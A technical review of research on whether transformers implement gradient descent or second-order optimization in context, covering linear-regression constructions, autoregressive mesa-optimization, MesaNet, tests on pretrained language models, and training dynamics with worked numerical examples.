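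They then made the problem harder for gradient descent. Half of the directions in the input had a variance of 100 and the other half a variance of 1. The directions changed with every sequence, so no fixed preconditioner in the weights could have corrected for them. Gradient descent now needed about 2,000 steps. The transformer did about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as on the easier data.

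Fu and colleagues also trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one token at a time, and its predictions did not improve from layer to layer, so not every network's predictions get better with depth. In any case, their argument depends on the transformer's rate of improvement, which is far too fast for plain gradient descent. One limitation is that each layer had its own readout, so the experiment shows that a better answer is available at each layer, but not that the network keeps one running estimate and updates it.

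The evidence also doesn't single out Newton's method. BFGS, which also uses curvature, showed a similar layer-by-layer pattern, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They proved that a transformer can run Iterative Newton, but their construction needs one layer per iteration and eight more for preparation and readout. With twelve layers it could run only four iterations, while the trained network matched 21, so the network must be using a more compact method than this construction.

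Fu and colleagues disagree with von Oswald and colleagues less than it appears. Fu and colleagues cite Vladymyrov and colleagues' result, that GD++ can converge at a second-order rate, as support for their own view. The layer-by-layer evidence rules out plain gradient descent in deep networks, but it can't rule out GD++. GD++ can be called an improved kind of gradient descent or a second-order method, and the difference is largely terminology. These experiments leave open the substantive question of which circuit a deep softmax network uses.

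### Beyond linear regression

Two papers from 2026 extend the approach to other tasks, and in both of them the softmax is useful instead of being a nuisance.

Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, study classification, where each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and the task is to find coefficients θ for which θ·x has the same sign as y. The loss is the average of exp(−y θ·x), which is large for examples on the wrong side. Its gradient adds up the examples, each weighted by its own exponential. A softmax also computes exponentials and divides them by their sum, so a single softmax head can produce the gradient divided by the loss. Using this as the step is called normalized gradient descent, and it keeps the steps from shrinking as the loss falls. For example, if y θ·x is 0 for one example and 2 for another,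 the exponentials are 1 and 0.14 and the softmax weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the step mostly follows the first example, which θ does not yet classify.

Zhang and Cao then proved that, with enough normally distributed examples, such a layer converges to the normalized step even when it is trained to copy a step of *plain* gradient descent. In their view, this suggests that transformers can discover algorithms different from the one they are trained to copy. A more mundane explanation is that softmax weights always sum to one, so the layer cannot make its step grow and shrink with the loss as the plain version does. As with Mahankali and colleagues' nonlinear targets, the architecture limits which algorithm the layer can learn. The training signal was also more direct than in the regression experiments, since the layer had to reproduce the result of an optimization step and not just predict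 a label. The result is therefore weaker evidence about whether optimization arises when it isn't the training target.

In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained transformers to predict sequences of symbols. To produce each new symbol, their generator picks one of the last few symbols at random and looks up what may follow it in a table. The table is the same for all sequences, so the model can store it in its weights. The probabilities of picking each position differ between sequences, and the model has to infer them from the context.

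An ordinary gradient step could make these probabilities negative or change their sum. Mirror descent avoids this by multiplying each probability by the exponential of the learning rate times its gradient, then rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. If two probabilities start at 0.5 and the exponents are 1 and 0, they become 0.73 and 0.27. D'Angelo and Flammarion showed that three attention layers can perform one such step. The first computes how likely each earlier position was to have produced each symbol, the second averages these likelihoods over the sequence, and the softmax in the third turns the averages into probabilities.

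Their trained three-layer networks were as accurate as one step of mirror descent, including on long sequences, where both were clearly worse than the best possible predictor. The single linear layer had also shared a weakness with its matching algorithm. The three-layer networks' attention patterns resembled the construction, and the first layer contained a close copy of the table. These similarities are much better evidence that the networks implement mirror descent than equal accuracy alone would be.

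However, one step from a fixed starting point is a single formula that one could describe without mentioning optimization. Repeated steps would be stronger evidence. A five-layer network performed about as well as two steps of mirror descent, but D'Angelo and Flammarion present this only as a comparison of accuracy. In some runs on long sequences, the network did better than two steps, which suggests it may have used a different method.

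## Does next-token training produce an internal optimizer?

Next-token training does produce an internal optimizer in small models trained on artificial sequences, provided that the rule behind the data changes from one sequence to the next. In the regression experiments, the training task was to learn from examples, so it isn't very surprising that some learning algorithm appeared. Language models instead learn to predict each token from the ones before it, in text that isn't divided into examples and queries. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) asked whether this kind of training also leads to gradient descent inside the forward pass.

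### Sequences with a hidden rule

The experiments used sequences of vectors (lists of numbers) instead of text. In the simplest version, each observation s is a vector of 10 numbers, and the next observation is W s plus noise. W is a random orthogonal matrix, so it rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Each sequence has its own W and contains 50 observations.

Two versions were harder. In the partly observed version, the system's state has 15 numbers, and the model receives only 5 mixtures of them. In the nonlinear version, a small random neural network transforms the state before W acts on it.

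To predict well, the model has to estimate W from the observations so far. One way is to look for the matrix Φ that minimises

L_t(Φ) = Σ ½ |s_{t'+1} − Φ s_{t'}|², summed over t' from 1 to t − 1

Each observation is the target for the one before it. If the observations are the numbers 8, 4 and 2, the pairs are (8, 4) and (4, 2), the loss is zero at Φ = 0.5, and the prediction is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The training code does not include this loss and only scores the model's prediction of the next observation. The hypothesis is that the trained network still minimises this loss, starting afresh at every position.

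### Pairing neighbouring observations

A gradient step on this loss needs s_{t'} and s_{t'+1} in the same token, but each input token holds only one observation. So if the hypothesis is right, an early layer should combine neighbouring observations in one token, much as a copying layer combined x and y in the regression construction.

The researchers checked this with linear probes, simple models trained to predict a given quantity from a frozen network's internal vectors. In a standard seven-layer transformer, a probe on the first layer's output at position 50 recovered observation 49 almost perfectly, but its error rose quickly for older observations. The first layer's attention, averaged over 2,048 sequences, went almost entirely to the current and previous positions.

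The partly observed task is a better test because the theory makes a different prediction for it. Each observation has five numbers and the state has fifteen, so the model needs at least three observations, and noise can make more of them useful. After the model was trained on this task, a probe at position 50 could recover observations 46 to 49. Similarly, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) reports that when part of the state is hidden, attention combines delayed measurements into an internal state that supports prediction.

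On the nonlinear task, the early feed-forward layers learned features close to those of the network that generated the data. The pairing step came after these layers, so the later layers had a linear problem to solve.

### Why the layers can't just repeat one step

With the pairs in place, a single linear attention layer can take one gradient step on L_t for all positions at once. In regression, taking more steps only required more layers because all the examples could attend to one another, which the causal mask prevents here.

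Suppose there are three examples, each with input 1 and target 1, so the right coefficient is 1, and each step adds 0.2 times the sum of the errors. The first position has seen one example, the second two and the third three, so after one layer their coefficients are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. For a proper second step, the third position should use the error its own coefficient makes, 0.4, on all three examples. But the earlier tokens contain the errors of their own, less informed coefficients, which are 0.8 and 0.6. The third position therefore takes too large a step, and after another layer it has overshot:

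| Layers | Gradient descent | Causally masked layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 1.16 |

Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023) found in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* that stacked causal layers approach the result of online gradient descent that takes the examples one at a time and uses a step size that never shrinks. This procedure is not guaranteed to converge.

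von Oswald and colleagues constructed a way around the problem. The least-squares prediction, with a small penalty I/λ on large coefficients, is

(Σ s_{t'+1} s_{t'}ᵀ) (Σ s_{t'} s_{t'}ᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ s_t

One gradient step from zero computes the first bracket. The earlier layers can therefore work on multiplying the current observation by the inverse matrix, and the last layer then needs to take only one gradient step. This is preconditioning computed from the prompt, as in GD++.

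For the sequence 8, 4, 2, and ignoring the penalty, the first bracket is 4 × 8 + 2 × 4 = 40 and the second is 64 + 16 = 80. Dividing the current observation, 2, by 80 gives 0.025, and multiplying that by 40 gives the correct prediction, 1. Linear attention can't divide, but it can approximate the quotient by repeated correction. Starting from x = 0, the rule x ← x + 0.01 × (2 − 80x) gives 0.02, 0.024 and 0.0248. Multiplying these by 40 gives predictions of 0.8, 0.96 and 0.992. Each correction compares x with the original observations, which stay the same from layer to layer, so the mask doesn't interfere with the calculation.

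### What the later layers compute

A single linear attention layer, given tokens that already contained neighbouring observations, again matched the theory most closely. Its loss converged to that of one gradient step with the best learning rate and starting coefficients, and its weights had the predicted pattern.

A six-layer linear network also learned very regular weights. The researchers could describe each attention head with 16 numbers instead of 3,200 weights, and averaging this compressed version with the trained network barely changed the loss. The compressed formula was still too convoluted to read as an optimizer, so they used probes again. They trained one probe to predict the next observation and another to predict the current observation multiplied by the inverse matrix. Both became more accurate at deeper layers and with longer contexts. The network therefore seems to improve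 its prediction and its preconditioning together, whereas the construction finishes preconditioning before it takes its one gradient step.

Full transformers, with softmax attention, feed-forward layers and one observation per token, showed the same pattern. As the context grew, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer models fell almost exactly as the errors of the constructed algorithm did after three and seven steps. The researchers had tuned the algorithm's constants to predict well, not to imitate the transformer.

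The probe for the preconditioned input is more informative than the probe for the next observation, which any network whose answer improves from layer to layer would pass. There is less reason to expect the preconditioned input to be present unless the network is solving something like least squares. Still, the evidence for full transformers consists of the expected intermediate quantities and errors, without the near-exact match in weights found for the single layer.

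There is also evidence that the network does not predict by finding the past observation most similar to the current one and predicting whatever followed it. Circuits called induction heads do this, and they begin with the same pairing step. This lookup needs a sharply peaked softmax, whereas least squares needs plain products, so the researchers replaced the softmax layers, one at a time, with linear layers trained to imitate them. When the observations had enough dimensions, replacing any layer from the second onwards hardly affected the loss, but the first layer, which does the copying for the pairing step, could not be replaced this way. Lookup also predicts worse as the number of dimensions grows, because close matches become rare, while least squares is barely affected.

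### A task the model did not train on

After training, von Oswald and colleagues gave the seven-layer transformer a regression problem in the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, where y = Wx for a new W and the inputs were unrelated to one another. The model had trained only on sequences in which each observation produced the next, yet its error fell as it saw more examples.

The transformer also made the mistake expected of a network that pairs all neighbours. Such a network correctly treats (x₁, y₁) as an example, but it also treats (y₁, x₂) as one, which is meaningless, so nearly half of its data is spurious. The transformer's error rose before it fell, as did that of ordinary least squares when the researchers ran it on the same mixture of real and spurious pairs. Language models sometimes show a similar early rise. The transformer's error dropped considerably when the researchers froze all its weights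 and trained a single separator token to put between the examples.

This shared mistake is some of the best evidence in the paper, since we would not expect a model that had learned to do regression from labelled examples to make it. It also shows that the transfer was limited, because the model kept applying the procedure that suited its training sequences, which happened to be useful, though not optimal, for the new task. The matrices W also came from the same distribution as in training.

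### When training doesn't lead to gradient descent

In a control experiment, the researchers used the same W for every sequence and varied only the starting state, and the optimizer disappeared. A single linear layer now did far better than a gradient step, its weights were harder to interpret, and in a six-layer network the probe for preconditioned inputs barely improved with depth. The models had evidently stored W in their weights. This makes the earlier probe results more convincing, because it shows that the probe doesn't succeed on every trained network. It also shows that next-token prediction alone isn't enough to produce an optimizer. The data must require the model to infer something new in each sequence, so the researchers still partly built in the result, through their choice of data instead of the format of the task.

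Mathematical work on simpler, noise-free sequences has found further conditions for gradient descent to emerge. *How do Transformers Perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (Sander, Giryes and colleagues, 2024) studies sequences in which each coordinate is a complex number that rotates by a fixed angle at every step. If each token already contains neighbouring observations, and many of the weights are restricted to a simple diagonal form, the best single linear layer takes one gradient step. Without the pairing, the best layer instead computes the rotation between the last two observations and applies it again, which gives a perfect prediction without gradient descent. Two observations are enough because there is no noise for averaging over the whole history to reduce.

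Sander and colleagues also trained deeper linear networks on paired tokens, using general orthogonal matrices. Beyond three layers, plain gradient descent with the same number of steps had errors orders of magnitude lower than the network's. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that each added layer contributes an efficient optimization step. The noise in von Oswald and colleagues' task may explain part of the difference, since it limits how accurate any method can be and so hides small errors. However, a full transformer with softmax and feed-forward layers beat gradient descent in Sander and colleagues' experiments.

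*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) studies how the weights change during training, not only which weights are best. Zheng, Huang and colleagues proved that, from suitable starting weights, one linear layer learns to perform exactly one step of gradient descent if the coordinates of the first observation are drawn independently from the same distribution with mean zero. If the first observation in every sequence is instead a list of ones, the layer generally doesn't learn this step, and their simulations suggest that it learns a preconditioned step.

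Even when the layer learns gradient descent, it may predict badly. If the starting values come from a normal distribution, its predictions average only a fifth of the true values, however long the context. This happens because coordinates in these sequences rotate but never change size, and a gradient step multiplies each prediction by the squared size of its coordinate. For starting values with variance 1, training settles on a learning rate of 1/5, so a coordinate of size 1 is predicted at 20% of its true value and one of size 2 at 80%. Errors on large coordinates add the most to the loss, which keeps the learning rate low for the smaller ones too. In regression, the inputs are fresh draws, so such differences average out over many examples.

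More layers can help. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) proves an error bound for deep linear transformers on noisy linear systems and shows that a broad class of single-layer ones is fundamentally limited. The result doesn't cover training.

### Building the optimizer in

If deep transformers use most of their layers to approximate least squares, a single layer that solves it exactly should be able to replace those layers. Von Oswald and colleagues designed such a layer, the mesa-layer. It produces queries, keys and values as usual, then finds the matrix Φ that best maps all the keys so far to their values, with a penalty on large coefficients, and applies Φ to the query. A two-layer network, with one softmax layer to pair the observations and one mesa-layer, predicted better than the seven-layer transformer on all three kinds of sequence. Ordinary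 transformers approached its performance as they got deeper. This fits the hypothesis that they approximate least squares, but transformers using any other accurate method would also approach that performance.

The original mesa-layer had to process tokens one at a time, which made training slow. In *MesaNet* (ICLR 2026), von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) replaced its solver with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative way of solving linear equations that can run for many positions in parallel. They trained language models of up to 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, with models differing only in their attention layer. Like other recurrent models, MesaNet compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, while a transformer keeps every token.

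MesaNet's average perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 13.79 over six text collections. The best earlier recurrent model in the comparison, Gated DeltaNet, had 13.87, and the transformer was about level with MesaNet. The similar averages conceal a difference, as MesaNet predicted better early in a text and the transformer better later on. Results on other tasks were mixed:

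| Task (1-billion-weight models) | MesaNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that needs longer context | 45.0% | 45.5% |
| Recalling facts from the context | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| Unscrambling words, 100 examples | 10.1% | 7.0% |

MesaNet also needs more computation than other recurrent models when it generates text. It used 30 solver iterations per prediction in training, but stopping the solver once its answer was accurate enough cut the average to about 9 with no loss of performance.

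In a 2024 workshop version of the sequence experiments, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues had suggested that transformers perform well in general because they are biased towards mesa-optimization. MesaNet gives this idea only modest support. Exact optimization helped among models with a fixed-size memory, but the transformer's large lead in recall suggests that keeping the original tokens available also matters a great deal.

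MesaNet is also not evidence that training discovers optimizers, because its designers wrote the solver into the architecture. Training does determine the problem the solver works on, by setting the matrices that produce the keys and values. Von Oswald and colleagues write that training discovers the objectives "though not the optimizers themselves".

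## Do large language models learn in context by gradient descent?

Large language models might learn in context by gradient descent, but the evidence for this is weak. The experiments described so far used small networks trained on numbers. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known claim about language models, that a GPT model reading a few solved examples in effect fine-tunes itself on them during the forward pass.

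### The claim of implicit fine-tuning

The argument starts from attention without the softmax. For a query q, the output then splits into what the layer would compute without the examples, W₀q, and a contribution from the examples:

W₀ q + Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · q) = (W₀ + Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ) q

Here vᵢ and kᵢ are the value and key of the i-th example token. Attending to the examples therefore has the same effect as adding a matrix to W₀. For example, keys 1 and 2 with values 3 and −1 add 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. A gradient step on a linear layer also adds a sum of this form, with errors in place of the values and inputs in place of the keys, so Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients".

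They then compared prompting with real fine-tuning in two GPT models, on six text classification tasks with up to 32 examples. To keep the two methods comparable, they fine-tuned only the matrices that produce keys and values, and took one training step per example, in the same order as in the prompt.

| Measure | 1.3 billion weights | 2.7 billion weights | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the answers corrected by fine-tuning that prompting also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | none given |
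| Similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention within the final question | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Agreement on which example tokens get most attention | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random attention |

Dai and colleagues also applied momentum, a common addition to gradient descent that averages recent steps, to the attention values. This raised a small language model's average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But momentum also makes attention favour recent tokens, which they note is known to help language models anyway.

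### Problems with the algebra and the scores

The algebra holds for every linear attention layer, including one with random weights. In the example above, 3 and −1 are simply whatever the value matrix produced. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, by contrast, each value is the error of a particular model on a particular example, which is why adding the values up reduces a loss. Dai and colleagues did not show that GPT's values are errors of anything. (A similar analogy exists for prompts that list attempts with their scores, which Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, compare to a reinforcement learning update. Their match is exact only under simplifying conditions.)

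The first row of the table is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any accurate method will correct most of the same mistakes. On SST2, a set of film reviews, prompting worked much better than the fine-tuning it was supposed to resemble. The smaller model got 92.7% right when prompted with examples but only 73.9% when fine-tuned, barely above the 70.5% it scored with no examples.

*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with the 1.3-billion-weight model and added a control, the same network before any training. An untrained network can't learn in context, so its score should be low. But the trained and untrained models both averaged about 0.09 over five tasks on the similarity of changes in attention output. A second measure, based on changes in attention, gave the original claim more support, with averages of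 about 0.22 for the trained model and 0.15 for the untrained one.

These scores are lower than the originals partly because Deutch and colleagues corrected a flaw in the metric. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each output vector to length 1 before subtracting the output without examples. After rescaling, part of that output remains in both differences and makes them look alike. Deutch and colleagues showed that two unrelated random changes can score 0.25 this way, more than either GPT model scored. Without the rescaling, the smaller model's average over six tasks fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

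Deutch and colleagues also pointed out a mismatch in how information flows. In real fine-tuning, the change to an early layer depends on the layers after it, through the backward pass. In a forward pass, an early layer's computation can't depend on later layers. When they fine-tuned each layer separately, using only a prediction read from that layer's own output, the average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167, which is still low.

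None of this counts against the results on regression. The inner model there is a linear function, so a layer could easily compute the gradient descent step. But Dai and colleagues' claim is about gradient descent on the whole language model, and a layer could hardly compute that gradient.

### Does the order of the examples matter?

Full-batch gradient descent adds up the gradients of all the examples before taking a step, so the order of the examples makes no difference. Language models, however, are often sensitive to the order of the examples in the prompt. *Order Matters* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-3's accuracy varied by tens of percentage points when only the order changed.

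In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested whether in-context learning is as sensitive to the order of examples as gradient descent is. They gave LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, eight examples of news classification in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied far more than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples, even when the fine-tuning used optimizers that process a few examples at a time, whose results can depend on order. GPT-J and Qwen-7B showed the same pattern.

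So full-batch gradient descent can't be the whole explanation. Gradient descent on one example at a time is harder to rule out, as Deutch and colleagues noted, because it depends on the order of the examples, as in-context learning does. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (1, 4), the coefficient starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5. Training in this order moves the coefficient to 1 and then 2.5, while the reverse order moves it to 2, where it stays. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned with a single pass of this kind. Shen and colleagues' earliest measurement of order sensitivity came after 20 passes, and they found that sensitivity shrinks as training goes on, so their test doesn't cover the single pass.

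The size of the effect also depends on the task. In the classification and regression tests of *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), reordering the examples produced a spread in loss of only about 11% of the average.

Shen and colleagues also compared the outputs of prompting and fine-tuning directly, on four datasets. Reordering the prompt changed the model's ten most likely next tokens less than replacing the prompt with fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On the news task, it reached 42% accuracy with 8 examples and needed 512 to reach 69%, an accuracy comparable to that of prompting with only a few examples.

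Two of their other arguments are weaker. They fine-tuned single value matrices as a stand-in for a small inner model, but an inner model need not correspond to a single matrix, and they acknowledge that they could not test every possibility. They also found that LLaMA's weights have far fewer near-zero entries than the hand-built construction, where over 99.99% of the key and query entries would be zero. But the same computation in rotated coordinates would have few zeros, so this finding rules out only the literal construction.

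### Recognising a task instead of fitting one

Shen and colleagues suggest that the prompted model needs so few examples because it recognises a task it learned in training, a possibility that Brown and colleagues left open for GPT-3. The regression experiments avoided this by using a new function each time. In a language model, swapping the labels in the prompt can help distinguish recognising a task from fitting the examples, since a method that fits the examples would learn the swapped labels. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, reports that smaller models often ignore the swap and answer from their training. But recognition can't explain everything, because *From Words to Numbers* (2024) shows that pretrained models can also do numerical regression from examples in a prompt.

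The first account is that the model condenses the examples into a task vector. Researchers record a model's internal vectors while it reads, for example, countries paired with their capitals, and extract one that represents the task. When they add it to the model's internal vectors in a new run without examples, the model tends to perform the task. *When Context Sticks* (2026) cites a comparison by Yin and Steinhardt in which few-shot learning in larger models depended mainly on the attention heads that carry such vectors. This account explains more about where the model stores the result than how it computes it. It is compatible with gradient descent, since a list of coefficients found that way would also be a vector.

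Induction heads, which look up an earlier match and copy what followed it, offer a simpler explanation. After reading "Ada Lovelace" once, a model with such heads will expect "Lovelace" the next time it sees "Ada". Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that this mechanism underlies in-context learning in general. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) cites experiments by Crosbie and Shutova in which disabling these heads substantially reduced few-shot performance. This doesn't show that copying is all that happens, because the gradient descent circuits for separate tokens also begin with a copying step and would fail without it.

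On the Bayesian account, which Xie and colleagues introduced, the model has learned many tasks in training and uses the prompt to infer which one applies. If the model initially gives two tasks equal probability, and each example is four times as probable under one as under the other, the odds after three examples are 64 to 1. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* also cites evidence that language models update their predictions in roughly this way when they have enough examples. But the Bayesian account describes what the model infers, and the model could compute that inference in several ways. In noisy linear regression with normally distributed coefficients, for instance, the Bayesian prediction is the ridge regression prediction, which gradient descent can approximate.

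### Context as a change of weights

A newer result revives the idea that a prompt changes the model's weights, and this time the mathematics is exact. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, looked at an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network whose first matrix is W. Let a be the attention output for the query without the context, and a_C the output with it. The network multiplies a_C by W, but it would get the same result from a if W changed by

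ΔW = W (a_C − a) aᵀ / |a|²

This matrix has rank 1, meaning its rows are all multiples of one list of numbers. As an example with single numbers instead of matrices, suppose W is 3 and the context changes the attention output from 2 to 2.5. The network computes 3 × 2.5 = 7.5, and a weight of 3.75 would give the same result with the original output of 2.

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to current designs and tested it on Gemma 3, Google's open-weight language model. In one test, the prompt asked for a Mars weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. With the right changes to its weights, the model produced the same text without the prompt.

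The existence of an equivalent weight change doesn't show that a model runs an optimization algorithm. Such a change exists for any prompt and any weights, trained or not, so it isn't evidence that training produced such an algorithm. It also depends on the query. If the context moves another query's attention output from 1 to 2, the equivalent weight is 6, not 3.75. Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute the changes for every token, and note that infinitely many other changes would work equally well. Fine-tuning, in contrast, produces one new set of weights that handles every query. Dherin and colleagues approximated this with a single averaged change, but tested it on a one-layer model trained on regression.

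Dherin and colleagues also show that, as the context grows token by token, the successive implied weight changes take the form of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this means little by itself, since any sequence of changes can be written that way. If a weight goes from 1 to 4 and then to 2, the first change is a gradient step of size 1 on the loss −3W, and the second is a step of the same size on the loss 2W, but both losses are derived from the changes after the fact. The process would count as optimization only if a loss that belongs to the task predicted the changes in advance. They found some evidence of this in a transformer trained on linear regression, where the implied changes aligned with those of actual fine-tuning, but that model, again, was trained to learn from examples.

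### Tests on newer language models

Three studies from 2026 test pretrained models more directly. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) gave the same examples to GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-7B and two simple classifiers. One classifier was logistic regression, standing in for gradient descent, and the other took a vote among the most similar examples. The language models' predictions matched the vote slightly more often. This is weak evidence against gradient descent, because a single gradient step from zero is also a vote weighted by similarity. More importantly, the language models stopped behaving like the classifiers when the examples were less relevant to the question. On SST-2 with 10 examples, the classifiers got 72% to 73% right and the language models 90% to 93%, presumably because the language models had already learned to judge sentiment.

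Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, looked for an error signal in Llama models. A model that has just read "gave a book to her" becomes more likely to use that construction again, and earlier work found that the effect is stronger when the verb rarely appears in that construction. Gradient descent would behave this way, since larger errors produce larger steps. Zhou and colleagues found information about how surprising the example was in the task vectors they extracted, but the models did not use it when they processed the next sentence. The vectors alone also did not reproduce the stronger effect of surprising examples, so if the models do learn from errors, these vectors don't capture it.

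Finally, in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) let models take real gradient steps on books as they read them. If attention already did the equivalent, the extra steps should add little. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average loss was 3.093 with about 2,000 tokens of context and 3.091 with 32,000. Adding gradient steps to the short context lowered it to 2.922. Three models with ordinary attention improved by 5% to 8%, while two hybrid models improved by less than 1%. Most of the hybrids' attention layers instead correct a small internal memory after every token, by a rule much like a gradient step. Saka concludes that these layers already do what the extra steps would add. If so, their designers built in the learning rule, as with the mesa-layer. However, the gains came from adapting to a book's style and vocabulary, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models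 use a few solved examples.

A prompt therefore does not seem to fine-tune the whole language model, at least in any sense that would differ from ordinary attention. Some layers may still fit a small inner model to the examples by gradient descent, particularly when the prompt contains a function the model has never seen. The best evidence of this in the small networks came from their weights and from mistakes they shared with the algorithm. None of these studies found comparable evidence in a pretrained language model.

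## How does the learning algorithm form during training?

In small transformers, the learning algorithm usually forms in jumps. The loss stays almost flat for a long time, drops suddenly, and may then level off and drop again. This pattern matters for whether training can build an optimizer, because gradient descent only moves the weights in directions that immediately lower the loss. Training can add the parts of an algorithm one at a time if each part helps as soon as it appears, but it is unclear why any part would form if none of them helps until all are in place.

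### Copying before gradient descent

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on separate tokens for inputs and targets. The network needed one layer for copying, which left one for a gradient step. During training, they tracked the loss and how strongly the first layer's output at each position depended on each input token.

Training took about ten times longer when inputs and targets were separate tokens than when they came already paired. Before the loss dropped to the level of one gradient step, the first layer's output became highly sensitive to the next token and stayed insensitive to the others. We would expect this pattern from a layer that copies each target into the token before it, so copying apparently formed before the gradient step.

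The researchers could not get this network to train with linear attention in the first layer, so they used softmax there. Their construction shows that linear attention can copy in principle, so suitable weights exist, but training didn't produce them.

The timing also varied a lot with the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training data. It also varied for a single layer with ready-made pairs. In some of ten runs, the layer made almost no progress for a long time, and then its loss fell abruptly to that of a gradient step. With a second attention head, the runs converged quickly and reliably.

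It is puzzling that the first layer learned to copy first, because a token that contains both x and y doesn't help prediction until a later layer compares it with the query.

### Why the loss stays flat and then drops

Suppose a network's output is a × b and the correct output is 1. Gradient descent changes a in proportion to b times the error, and b in proportion to a times the error. If both start at zero, neither changes. If both start at 0.01 and the step size is 0.5, each grows by about half at every step for the first seven steps, but their product is still so small that the squared error is 0.94. Over the next five steps, the squared error falls to 0.04.

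The point where both weights are zero is a saddle point. The loss surface is level there but slopes downwards in some directions, here as a and b grow together. Training that starts near a saddle point leaves it slowly and then speeds up. Attention layers multiply their value weights by their key and query weights, so they have this kind of saddle point where all these weights are zero. Researchers usually start training close to it.

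The same example suggests why the seed matters. If a starts at 0.01 and b at −0.008, they mostly cancel out at first. Training then continues roughly as if both had started at 0.001, which adds about six steps to the plateau. A second head provides another chance of a good start, which may be why it helped, but this is untested.

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a task that is closer to copying. Each sequence has T random tokens, and the target depends only on the last one, through a fixed matrix. The model must learn both which token to attend to and which matrix to apply. At first it attends equally to all tokens, so the last one gets a weight of 1/T. This gives a weak learning signal, but enough for the matrix to start learning. The attention scores get no signal while the learned matrix is zero, because attention then has no effect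 on the layer's output. Once the learned matrix begins to align with the correct one, attention shifts towards the last token. This strengthens the signal for the matrix, which in turn strengthens the signal for attention, and the loss suddenly falls.

In this simple model, the length of the plateau grows roughly in proportion to the sequence length T and to the square root of the token length d. Two-layer transformers showed the same sudden drop, but their plateau length depended less on T and much more on d. Doubling T made the plateaus about 1.74 times as long, while doubling d made them almost 2.5 times as long. Repeating the relevant token twice as often cancelled the effect of doubling T.

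The two-layer regression network may have started the same way. Before any training, its first layer mixes a little of every token into every other, so the second layer has a faint signal to learn from. Once the second layer makes some use of joined pairs, better copying slightly lowers the loss, so the first layer receives a gradient towards better copying. The sensitivity curves cover only the first layer, so they can't confirm this. But *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports similar hidden progress in small transformers trained on tasks such as adding up numbers in a moving window, where attention improves gradually while the loss is still flat.

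### One drop or a staircase

The number of drops depends on whether the attention layer has separate key and query matrices or a single merged one. Theorists often merge them because the output of linear attention depends only on their product. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2025) showed that merging them changes how the layer learns, even though a layer with enough heads can compute the same functions either way.

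With a merged matrix, training can come to rest in only two places, the saddle point at zero and the best solution. The loss has one plateau and one drop. When the inputs vary equally in all directions and the starting weights are tiny, the layer's prediction at time t in training is

ŷ(t) = σ(t) × (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query)

This is the prediction of one gradient step from zero with learning rate σ(t). The layer computes a gradient step throughout training, and training only raises this learning rate, slowly at first and then quickly, to the best value for a single step, which Ahn and colleagues had derived. At half of that value, the layer already achieves three quarters of the final reduction in loss. A partly trained layer is therefore useful, and the plateau comes from the slow start of training.

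With separate keys and queries, the loss falls in a staircase. In the simplest version, each head has one key vector and one query vector, and for inputs of D numbers there are 2^D places where training could come to rest. From a small start it visits D + 1 of them, in a fixed order. At each drop, one head learns to handle one more direction of the input, beginning with the direction in which the inputs vary most. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-head layer on inputs whose variances in four directions were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their formula gives these losses for the successive plateaus:

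| Directions learned | Loss with 31 examples | Loss with unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0 |

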